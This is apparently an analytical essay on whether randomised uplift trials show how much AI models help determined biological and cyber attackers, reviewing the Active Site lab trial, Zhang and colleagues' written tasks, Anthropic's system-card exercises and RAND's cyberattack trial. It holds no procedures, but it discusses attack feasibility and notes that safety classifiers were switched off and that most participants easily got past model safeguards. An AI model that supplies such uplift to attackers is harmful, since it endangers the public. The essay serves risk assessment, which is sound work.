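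Nobody has measured the real curve of success against effort for a biological attack, but part of it has been forecast. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) draws on a survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, who estimated how often science graduates could synthesise a known virus in a laboratory without new AI help. The median forecast was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. The forecast success rate more than quadruples between three and six months, as it would on the approach to a threshold, then doubles between six and twelve, as on the hard task.

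If AI doubled people's effective time, these forecasts imply a gain of 2.7 points for people who work three months and 3.5 for those who work six, so a three-month trial would give a lower bound on the six-month group's gain. If AI instead saved everyone three months, the six-month group would gain only about 1.8 points, assuming the forecasts rise steadily between six and twelve months, and the trial would overstate that group's gain. The answers spanned several orders of magnitude, so the forecasts can't support fine distinctions. But they leave open whether a trial would understate or overstate the gain for people who work longer, even on the same task.

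### What counts as an hour of effort

Effort here includes time at a desk or laboratory bench, persistence, reading, spending money and searching for the right specialist. Someone who tries again after a failure learns what doesn't work. AI can shorten the reading by picking out the relevant page. Money can buy a course, better equipment or a specialist's time, and an hour with the right specialist may help as much as weeks of working alone.

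Effective hours put all of this on one scale, but the conversion is only approximate. An attacker who has to hide a project's purpose cannot question colleagues as freely as a student can, and may spend many hours on secrecy that don't advance the task. Someone with 1,000 hours may therefore have far fewer effective hours. If AI takes the place of a colleague whom the attacker dares not ask, it also provides help that the attacker could not easily have got through more effort. Both considerations make it more plausible that the trials give a lower bound.

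How long attackers persist also matters. Righetti assumes that the number still trying roughly halves each time the time spent doubles, so only about 16% of those who put in a month would continue to six. Many attackers may therefore be closer to trial participants than to the model's 1,000-hour attackers.

In the model, people also work equally hard with and without AI, but volunteers might use AI to finish early instead of doing better. If AI contributes the equivalent of 100 hours of work on the easy task but volunteers then stop after 50 hours of their own, 52.8% of them succeed, and the measured gain falls from 23.9 percentage points to 13.4. A determined attacker would keep going, so a trial could understate what AI can add. However, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in the two arms reported similar levels of effort throughout on a standard workload questionnaire.

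### Deadlines and time saved

A trial's deadline can make it look as if AI gives people a new ability when it only saves them time. Suppose everyone in a trial would eventually finish the task, but people with AI would finish three weeks sooner. If the trial ends before the slower group is done, researchers count those still working as failures, and AI will seem to have enabled people to do something they otherwise couldn't. This effect accounts for the whole gain on the easy task, since the control arm would also reach 63.2% with 100 more hours.

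If the control arm catches up when given more time, that is a sign that AI is replacing effort attackers would supply anyway. One extension may not reveal this, because the gap can grow before it closes. On the threshold task, with AI saving 100 hours, the gap between the arms is 0.2 points at 100 hours, reaches 16.5 points at 950, and is back to 0.2 at 1,800. A trial extended from 100 hours to 900 would show a widening gap, and its readers might conclude that AI multiplies effort, even though it saved the same 100 hours throughout.

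The extra time the control arm needs to match the AI arm is a more informative measure. If the control arm needs 100 extra hours at both a 100-hour and a 200-hour deadline, AI is substituting for a fixed amount of work. If it needs 200 extra hours at the longer deadline, AI is multiplying effort. On the easy task, a 200-hour trial would find 77.7% success with AI in the first case and 86.5% in the second. With enough participants, a trial with two deadlines could therefore distinguish between these explanations, which a trial with one deadline cannot do.

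In cell culture, one of the five laboratory tasks Hong and colleagues tested, the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average. That average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study period, so it combines faster success with more frequent success. In the AI arm, 69% completed the task, against 55% in the control arm. The average therefore doesn't show that AI saved six days for people who would have succeeded anyway.

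AI did not significantly reduce the time taken on the other four tasks. But when the researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, they found that 21 of the steps had been completed by a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm. They conclude that AI sped up progress without consistently raising final completion within the study period, and they suggest that future studies may need to run for longer. More time might let more of the AI arm finish the tasks, or it might let the control arm catch up. If the full sequence of tasks requires well over 156 hours, the AI arm could finish first and the control arm could catch up later.

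### Knowledge that effort does not supply

The model so far assumes that anyone who works long enough succeeds. That is wrong for some tasks, because people can lack knowledge that they would never gain by working longer. We can represent this with a ceiling on the success rate. Suppose that only 20% of people would ever work out one essential step of the easy task, however long they tried. Without AI, 7.9% of participants and 19.9% of attackers then succeed. If AI explains the step well enough to raise the ceiling to 60% but saves no time, those figures rise to 23.6% and 59.6%. Attackers gain 39.7 points and participants gain 15.7, because more attackers work long enough to finish the rest of the task. The trial figure is therefore a safe lower bound in this case.

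Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes kinds of tacit knowledge, or know-how that written instructions tend to leave out. One kind is physical skill, such as handling a pipette, which people acquire through practice. Sandbrink expects AI laboratory assistants to have little effect on it. Another kind consists of small, unwritten adjustments to a procedure that an experienced person could explain. AI could supply some of these, though a patient worker might also find them by trial and error. A third kind comes from combining expertise in several fields, which a lone worker might never manage, however many hours they spent.

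People can also fail because they don't know which question to ask. Sandbrink cites a hypothesis that the lead scientist of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, who had a doctorate in virology, may not have grasped the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. More searching doesn't help someone who doesn't know they are wrong, but a language model may point out the mistake unprompted. The same scientist failed at a separate laboratory step despite having written instructions for it. Sandbrink's suggestion that an AI assistant might have helped is speculative, but the cases show educated, motivated people failing to make up for missing knowledge through effort.

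Experts disagree about how common such barriers are. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses. Righetti also notes that a science graduate who spends more than two years acquiring laboratory skills could have earned a doctorate instead. On that view, people could gain much of the seemingly unobtainable knowledge through very long effort, and the barrier is that few will make that effort.

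Tests of AI models give only partial guidance. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Epoch AI explains that the questions were meant to be impossible to answer from the internet and often to depend on tacit knowledge. If a model answers them well, it offers something that a search engine doesn't. But the people who wrote the questions learned the answers somehow, so an attacker with the right training or colleague might learn them too.

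### The dispute over information available elsewhere

Much of the published argument about substitution concerns information. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn proposed a "Principle of Substitution", under which a language model does not contribute to the danger if another source could replace it "with only a little inconvenience". On this view, stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia will do it. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the inconvenience at "a few hours of googling" for someone with reasonable background knowledge, and infers that AI can't give many more people access.

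A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* replied with an example from programming. Someone who wants a custom web application could spend hours learning online how to build one, but asking ChatGPT is much easier. The chatbot changes what people get done, even though all the information it gives them may already be online. Another commenter, who has a degree in molecular biology, thought a would-be bioterrorist should probably just take an undergraduate microbiology course, and worried little about terrorists who aren't committed enough to do that.

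The principle is right about attackers whose chance of success barely rises with more hours, such as those who would succeed at the easy task 99.3% of the time anyway. It is wrong about attackers near a threshold, for whom 100 hours out of 1,000 raises the chance of success from 50% to 66%. Whether an inconvenience is "little" therefore depends on how close attackers already are to succeeding, and we can't tell that from the availability of the information. The biologist's remark covers only committed attackers, not people who would use a chatbot but would never sit through the course.

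1a3orn adds a "Blocker Principle", under which lack of information must be a significant obstacle for a language model to help much. If something else makes up 99.9% of the difficulty of making a bioweapon, a language model can remove only the remaining 0.1%. 1a3orn compares this with nuclear weapons, where uranium is harder to obtain than physics textbooks. Peppin and colleagues argue similarly, in more detail, that gathering information is usually an early stage of an attack, and that equipment, materials and laboratory skill remain formidable barriers whatever a chatbot explains.

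The principle is sound if the other obstacle stops everyone, but if it stops only most people, an obstacle's share of the total difficulty is a misleading measure of how much removing it would help. If half of the people who could get past the material obstacles lack the information they need, supplying it doubles the rate of success, even if nearly all the difficulty comes from other obstacles.

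This dispute requires separating the time AI saves attackers from the abilities it gives them, but some claims from AI companies mix the two. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that language models without safeguards could "accelerate" a bad actor compared with internet access alone, and also enable tasks that the person could not otherwise accomplish. *Propaganda or Science* objects that the statement gave readers no way to check either claim. Experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to draw dangerous knowledge out of the models, and 1a3orn asks whether they had also spent 150 hours looking for it online. That is the right comparison because the same effort goes into searching the internet as into questioning the model.

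Peppin and colleagues reviewed early studies that compared language models with the internet and found none that had clearly established a statistically significant gain, but the models those studies tested are now long out of date. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the same forum, Anthropic had reported by May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold in trials on acquiring bioweapons.

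The study by Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about a few hours of searching more directly. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest biology tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Extended searching therefore did not replace the model for novices. However, the commenter had in mind people with background knowledge, and a determined attacker might spend months searching. The result rules out the strong form of the substitution argument, that anyone can quickly find the same help elsewhere, but not the weaker form, that a persistent attacker can eventually find it.

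### Cheaper attempts and the number of attackers

Even if the weaker form is right and AI only saves attackers time, that saving may draw in more people. If ten groups attempt an attack each year and 20% succeed, with or without AI, there are two successes on average. With 20 groups and the same success rate, there are four. The expected number of successful attacks has doubled even though the uplift per attempt is zero, and a trial that assigns tasks to its participants cannot detect that increase.

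This reply is strongest where substitution most weakens the lower-bound reading. On the easy task, almost all attackers succeed without AI, so AI adds fewer than three successes per 1,000 attackers, and three additional attackers would add as many.

How much attempts would rise is much less certain. Righetti's rule about persistence, that half as many people last twice as long, gives one rough answer. Halving the time a task requires would double the number of people who last long enough to finish it, while saving 100 hours out of 1,000 would increase that number by only about 11%. The rule applies to people who have already begun and doesn't estimate how many would begin.

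Righetti assumes that AI would also increase the number of attempts. In a scenario where AI gives strong help with both laboratory work and planning, the share of science graduates who try to make a virus for an attack doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year, because more people may try if they know that AI improves their chances. Someone who expects a project to take a year with a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Under Righetti's central estimates, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from about 0.15% to about 1%. AI also raises success rates sharply in this model, and a rough recalculation from the same estimates suggests that a little under half of the increase comes from the additional attempts.

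The number of attempts may not respond so strongly. Sandbrink argues that if AI makes a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more groups may try it, making it more likely that one succeeds. 1a3orn answers that the same could be said of online videos, textbooks and community laboratories. That is a fair objection to singling out AI, but those sources are already part of the baseline, and AI could still attract more people by making the work even easier.

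More seriously, the effort required may not be what holds people back. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* suggests that hardly anyone attempts this kind of attack even now, and bets that better language models won't change that. Righetti notes that the Covid-19 pandemic showed what a virus can do, but does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of Islamic State or al-Qaeda. If very few people want to cause an epidemic, making it easier will lead few more to try. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on models that anyone can download, estimates that releasing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, but says the figure depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

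The model by Clymer and colleagues leaves this effect out because it assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. Here, that would mean choosing a number high enough to include attempts by people whom AI might attract.

Trials could measure a small part of the effect by letting participants choose their tasks. When Hong and colleagues did this, a larger proportion of participants with AI started the tasks. But these were volunteers already being paid to be in the laboratory, so their choices show only that AI can make a daunting technical task easier to begin. The decision to attack anyone depends on motives that such a trial does not measure.

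## Trials with biology tasks

Laboratory work is a demanding test of the lower-bound interpretation. It takes weeks, so people have time to make up for missing help, and part of it requires manual skill that a chatbot can describe but cannot supply. Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of this kind in 2025 at Active Site, a research non-profit. Active Site reported that AI helped less than many experts had expected.

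### Results of the Active Site trial

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

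| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The intervals are wide relative to the gains, partly because few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The researchers chose the sample size assuming that 40.4% of the AI arm and 18.8% of the control arm would complete the core tasks. Forecasters also expected far more successes than occurred. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

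After the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42. If the model is right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

Every interval in the table includes zero, so the trial gives no positive lower bound on uplift, even for people like its own volunteers. Hong and colleagues put more weight on the upper end of the pooled interval, which makes an effect above 2.6-fold unlikely. That upper limit applies to novices using mid-2025 models, not to attackers.

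### How the rules affected measured uplift

The volunteers worked under restrictions that real attackers would not face, but also had advantages that they would lack, so these differences do not all bias the result in the same direction.

The ban on posting, email and messaging probably raised measured uplift, because participants in the AI arm could still ask a model for help when they couldn't ask other people. How much this matters depends on the attacker. A group that includes a biologist can ask that person, but a loner who fears discovery is in much the same position as participants in the control arm.

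The ban on studying at home held back both arms. Evening reading can help make up for not having a tutor, so the control arm may have lost more, which would also raise measured uplift. But participants may learn more in an evening with a good model than with a textbook, in which case the ban lowered measured uplift. Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and ran fewer internet searches than the control arm, so the model seems to have replaced some searching. For factual knowledge, at least, the ban probably held back the control arm more.

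The effect of pay is harder to judge. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so the wage and completion bonus kept them attending, but may not have made them as persistent as someone who badly wants to succeed. The pay scheme gives no indication of which arm would have gained more from extra persistence.

The trial allows a rough check of whether persistent people gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues separately analysed the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished everything early. In cell culture, 79.7% of this group succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a gain of 17.2 points, compared with 13.6 among all participants. The larger gain is weak evidence that persistence matters, because 21 of the 25 people left out had failed the task, and removing failures from both arms widens the gap between their success rates. The risk ratio was similar, at 1.28 for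 this group and 1.25 for all participants, and on the other tasks the gain differed by about a point or less.

The data give little support to the argument that the volunteers' lack of practice with AI made the measured uplift too low. In cell culture, participants who reported more experience with language models before the trial gained less from AI than those who reported less experience, though the difference was well within the range of chance. But self-reported experience is a poor measure of skill, and months of practice on one laboratory problem might matter more than years of everyday chatbot use.

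Hong and colleagues also found that heavier use of AI did not predict success. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to one. In cell culture, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. This result counts only weakly against complementarity, the idea that AI makes people's own effort more productive. If that idea is right, one might expect heavy users to do clearly better, but participants chose how much to ask, and people who are struggling ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

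Because the safety classifiers were switched off, the measured uplift overstates how much AI helps attackers whom the public product's safeguards would stop. There may be few such attackers, since Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards on the models they used.

The researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, although participants had to pick the right items from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. An attacker would first have to obtain the laboratory and materials. The trial doesn't measure whether AI helps with that step. If AI doesn't help, the gain in points for a whole attack is smaller than the gain for the laboratory steps. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project on their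 own.

### Time saved or ability added

The laboratory data include the day each person first succeeded, so they offer some evidence on whether AI saved time or enabled people to do something they otherwise couldn't. For each task, plotting the share of each arm that had succeeded by each day gives two curves. The average gap between them equals the average time saved divided by the length of the trial. If the control arm is catching up, the final gap should be smaller than the average gap.

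Pipetting fits this pattern. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by about day two and half of the control arm by about day three, and successful participants typically needed five attempts with AI and eight without. AI saved an average of 3.25 days out of 53, so the gap in the share of participants who had succeeded averaged about 6 percentage points over the trial, and it was 4 points at the end. The difference in average time was not statistically significant, although the difference between the full curves of success over time was. The most natural reading is that AI spared people some practice that most of them would otherwise have done, and a determined attacker would gain very little from that beyond a few days.

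In cell culture, by contrast, the gap in success rates between the arms seems to have stayed roughly steady, with no sign that the control arm was catching up. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, and half of the control arm by day 45. The AI arm saved an average of 6.02 days, which means the gap averaged about 11 percentage points over the whole trial, compared with nearly 14 at the end. But cells need time to grow, and if nobody could finish in the first ten days, the gap over the remaining weeks also averaged about 14 points.

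That doesn't prove that AI added ability, because the trial ended too early to show whether the control arm would have caught up in the following weeks.

The control arm's success rate is more informative about attackers. Without AI, 55% of novices learned cell culture within eight weeks, while also working on other tasks. Attackers prepared to spend a year on it might well succeed more than 86.4% of the time without AI, in which case AI could not raise their success rate by the measured 13.6 points. The lower-bound reading is therefore doubtful for cell culture, even though it is the task with the clearest measured gain.

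On the harder tasks, only 12% of the control arm produced the virus and only 7% measured RNA correctly. Attackers working without AI could therefore do far better than these volunteers and still have much to gain from using it. The measured gains on these tasks are small and uncertain, and could easily underestimate how much AI would help someone who keeps trying.

Part of the gain in virus production may come from an easier step, cell culture. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and 53 people in the AI arm qualified, compared with 42 in the control arm. Of those who qualified, 26% produced the virus with AI and 21% without. If the rate had been 21% in both arms, the AI arm's lead across all participants would have been 3 percentage points instead of 6.3. The lead in cell culture can therefore explain about half of the gain, although the people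 who qualified in each arm may have differed in skill. An attacker who could master cell culture without AI would not get that half of the gain.

### Wrong advice and the dispute over tacit knowledge

Some commentators took the low success rates as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. The disagreement matters for whether the trials give a lower bound, because people who persist can build manual skill with or without AI, whereas better models could raise the success rate with AI without changing the unaided rate.

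Some evidence supports the first view. Participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling or a healthy cell looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. But cell culture turned out to be much easier for novices than the researchers had expected. They had thought it would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

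A reanalysis of the DNA assembly task gives stronger evidence for the second view. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them. This can be done entirely on a computer, so AI should be good at it.

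In the AI arm, the bench work may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, and only 12 succeeded, which implied a 21% success rate for the bench work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for the bench work may have been as high as 41%.

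If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI arm. The control arm's rate was 18%, so the AI arm would have finished about 14 points ahead instead of 3 points behind. This calculation is optimistic because, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, people who chose wrongly may also have been worse at bench work. Even so, it shows that measured uplift can depend heavily on a single piece of advice.

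More effort would have helped those 31 people only if they had spent it questioning the plan, for instance by asking another model or studying how the method works. Repeating the same plan would not have helped, because the wrong pieces do not fit together however carefully someone pipettes. Participants could send off their DNA for sequencing and get the result within a day, so a persistent person would have learned that something was wrong, though not necessarily what.

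Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same difficulty in a newer model. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while those who did not tended to carry them forward. An attacker could acquire that knowledge through months of study, so wrong advice makes the trial underestimate what a well-prepared attacker could achieve with the same models. But the same study would also raise the attacker's chances without AI, so their uplift may or may not be larger than the volunteers'.

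Newer models remove some of the problem without any extra effort from the user. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Novices write many such questions, so a repeat of the trial with newer models could well find a larger gain. This is a good reason to think that the 2025 result understates how much AI helps novices today, but it doesn't depend on any difference between attackers and volunteers.

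Findings about language models tend to go out of date. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford study that revisited 50 widely cited findings. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings the researchers tested no longer held or had become much weaker. But laboratory trials are slow to repeat. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

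Smaller trials are quicker but inconclusive. The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared an AI reasoning model with internet access alone, using about ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Suppose such a pilot has five people in each arm, and four succeed with AI but only one without. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The pilot was useful for learning how to run such a study, but it was too small to give a meaningful lower bound.

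### Written tasks and models working alone

AI made a much larger difference in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, although its participants used models of the same generation. The tasks were written questions and computer problems in biology, with no lab work. Novices with AI had about four times the odds of answering correctly compared with people who had only the internet (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87).

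An odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly 3.5 times as high. Ten participants without a scientific background did most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, while 47 people with scientific training did the computer problems under one condition each. The sample was small, although participants answered many questions.

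Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best answers at intervals, so theirs is one of the few trials that show how extra time affects scores. On most sets of questions, scores with AI rose as people kept working, while scores without AI stayed largely flat. The gap widened with effort over these hours, as we would expect if AI and effort are complements. This is the best evidence from the biology trials that measured uplift is a lower bound. The evidence is limited, though, because participants without AI may have stopped trying on questions they had little hope of answering. A motivated person with several months might also learn enough virology to start closing the gap.

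In one long virology exercise, the researchers gave everyone the published paper that describes the key method. Participants without AI scored 0.582 and those with it scored 0.534, so the advantage of AI disappeared. A determined attacker might find that paper without AI. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer, but the result is what one would expect if much of AI's help is finding the right source.

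Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 0.492 by themselves and novices with AI scored 0.253. On a broader set of laboratory questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. There were exceptions, including a set of very hard general questions on which novices with AI beat even the best model. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher.

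This result supports the success claim, that attackers with AI do at least as well as trial participants. Someone who knew no biology would have beaten the average participant on these questions by copying a model's answers word for word. Participants would have scored higher with a little practice, or simply by relying more on the models. An attacker who cares about the answer is likely to discover this eventually.

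Attackers do not necessarily gain more from AI than trial participants do. On a set of questions about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 without AI and 0.413 with it, a gain of 31 points. Experts with the internet scored 0.310. An attacker who started at the experts' score would have to reach 0.619 with AI to gain as much as the novices, which is about 50% higher than the models' own average of 0.411. Merely copying the models' answers would add 10 points. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so an attacker with their training and more time would probably start from a higher score and have less to gain.

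### Whether novices are the wrong group

Critics of the Active Site trial object that undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience are the wrong people to study. They argue that the attackers most likely to cause a catastrophe have training, which helps them judge a model's advice and ask it better questions. On this view, a weak result for novices is not reassuring, because the people AI helps most were not in the trial.

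Whether novices are the right group depends on the threat. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Four fifths of the Active Site participants were undergraduates, mostly in scientific subjects, so their skills match that threat reasonably well even if their motives don't. We can learn much less from them about a team with an experienced virologist. It would be possible to recruit and randomise a hundred such experts, but nobody has yet published a laboratory trial that does this.

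Planning studies have compared people with different levels of training, and the early evidence favoured the critics. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' accuracy by 0.25. Scores for completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. The experts also used a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one, so the experts' larger gain may reflect the model they used. GPT-4 is also far behind current systems.

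Newer trials by developers use people with doctorates. In its April 2026 documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it asked biologists without weapons experience to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six worked with only the internet, ten with Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve with Mythos Preview, each for up to 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

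Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the control group's. But no participant in any group produced a complete protocol, so the gain in success rate was zero. The same improvement could turn failure into success for a specialist able to repair four mistakes but not six. Because of this floor effect, the trial's gain of zero percentage points would be a valid lower bound but would have no practical value.

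An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using Opus 4.6. Both groups had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread it over four days instead of three. Anthropic notes that trial conditions may explain some of the differences. Because the groups were small, chance may also explain them, but an extra day could plausibly matter as much as a new version of the model.

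When Mythos Preview wrote the protocol with tools but without a biologist, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. As with the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the participants added little to the model's own performance. An attacker with the same access should therefore do at least as well as these participants, regardless of how well the attacker would do without the model.

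Anthropic also asked specialists to rate how much the model helped them develop catastrophic scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. Several evaluators concluded that the model helps users most in the areas they know least, although one cautioned that errors are also hardest to notice outside one's own field. A patient attacker could do without the saved time, but filling a gap in another field could matter more if the attacker would never have acquired that knowledge alone.

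With the same model, the specialists usually produced largely feasible scenarios, while none of ten biologists with doctorates but no weapons or defence background produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic takes this as support for the view that the model multiplies existing ability. But the results can't show that specialists gain more from the model than the biologists do, because no specialists worked without it and much of their lead may have existed already.

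A later exercise suggests that AI narrows such leads. For the Mythos 5.1 system card of September 2026, five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models and worked on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists would presumably have been well ahead without AI. If so, the generalists gained more, and the uplift claim fails for people who start with more relevant knowledge.

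Five teams are too few to establish this, and the exercise had no teams without AI. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is their opinion about what they could have done in 16 hours. The design does address one common objection to uplift trials. Participants' lack of practice with language models usually makes results too low, and pairing each biologist with a language-model expert mostly removes that problem.

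Later models have not clearly changed these findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports biological results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1. In November the company introduced Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the world's most powerful model. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons rests mostly on exercises in which people tried to get strategic advice and original ideas from the model. Such exercises reveal a model's weaknesses, but without a control group they can't measure uplift and so can't provide a bound.

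The baseline also matters in the developers' trials. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. That is a sensible way to track the total effect of AI. The uplift from any single new model is smaller, because an attacker who loses access to one model today can turn to another.

The critics are right that people with more training get further with AI, and we can learn little from a trial of novices about how far. But the evidence leans toward greater uplift for novices, at least on tasks where current models can supply the knowledge they lack, because experts start closer to success. Experts could still gain more on tasks so hard that even they usually fail, such as the complete virus protocol.

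### How the trials compare

The last column of the table gives the likely error in treating the trial's gain in points as a minimum for a determined attacker using the same models. "Too high" means the attacker would probably gain less than the participants did.

| Trial | Limits on effort | Help barred | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: 153 novices, laboratory work | 156 hours over eight weeks; no study at home | Questions to other people, online or in person; AI in the control arm | Too high for pipetting and perhaps cell culture; probably too low for harder tasks |
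| Zhang and colleagues: 57 novices, written and computer tasks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks; hourly pay for most written work, with no reward for accuracy | AI in the control condition | Too low for novices who learn to use AI well; too high for attackers with expert knowledge |
| Los Alamos pilot: about ten novices, laboratory work | Small pilot | AI in the control arm | Unknown, because chance could explain almost any result |
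| OpenAI's 2024 study: 50 experts and 50 students, planning | Five-hour sessions | AI in the control arm | Unclear, because grades do not translate into success rates |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview: biologists with doctorates, virus protocol | 16 hours within three days | AI in the control group | Too low, because nobody produced a complete protocol |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1: five biologists paired with AI experts, crop defence | 16 hours | None reported; every team had AI | No uplift figure, because there was no control group |

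## Trials with cyberattack tasks

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so an AI system can in principle carry out every step itself, which it can't do in a laboratory. Researchers have tested AI both as an adviser to people and as a replacement for them, partly on the same tasks. The two uses have very different implications for whether uplift trials give a lower bound on how much AI helps real attackers.

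### RAND's trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants who ranged from novices to people with technical skills. Participants in the AI arm could use models including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks included three attack chains, each a series of questions that make up a complete attack on a practice system.

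AI had mostly insignificant effects on whether people completed the chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

These two figures are less precise than they look. Suppose half the participants had been novices and half technical people, and that AI raised completion from 20% to 38% in the first group and from 50% to 55% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the novices' gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. The 13-point difference between the two gains would have an interval from about −17 to 43. A trial of this size can therefore suggest, but not establish, that novices gain more than technical people. Aguirre and colleagues call their evidence for this limited.

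Speed showed the same pattern, though again without statistical significance. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, saving 55% of the time, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, saving 29%. If technical participants needed no more time than novices without AI, it saved them at most about half as many hours as it saved novices. We would expect this if much of the help was basic knowledge that technical people already have.

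However, the speed comparison includes only people who finished. AI may have helped some weaker novices, who would otherwise have failed, to finish slowly, and their times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

### Help with getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people a mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than improving their work equally at every stage. Of all the trial results, this one comes closest to showing that AI supplies something a determined attacker already has.

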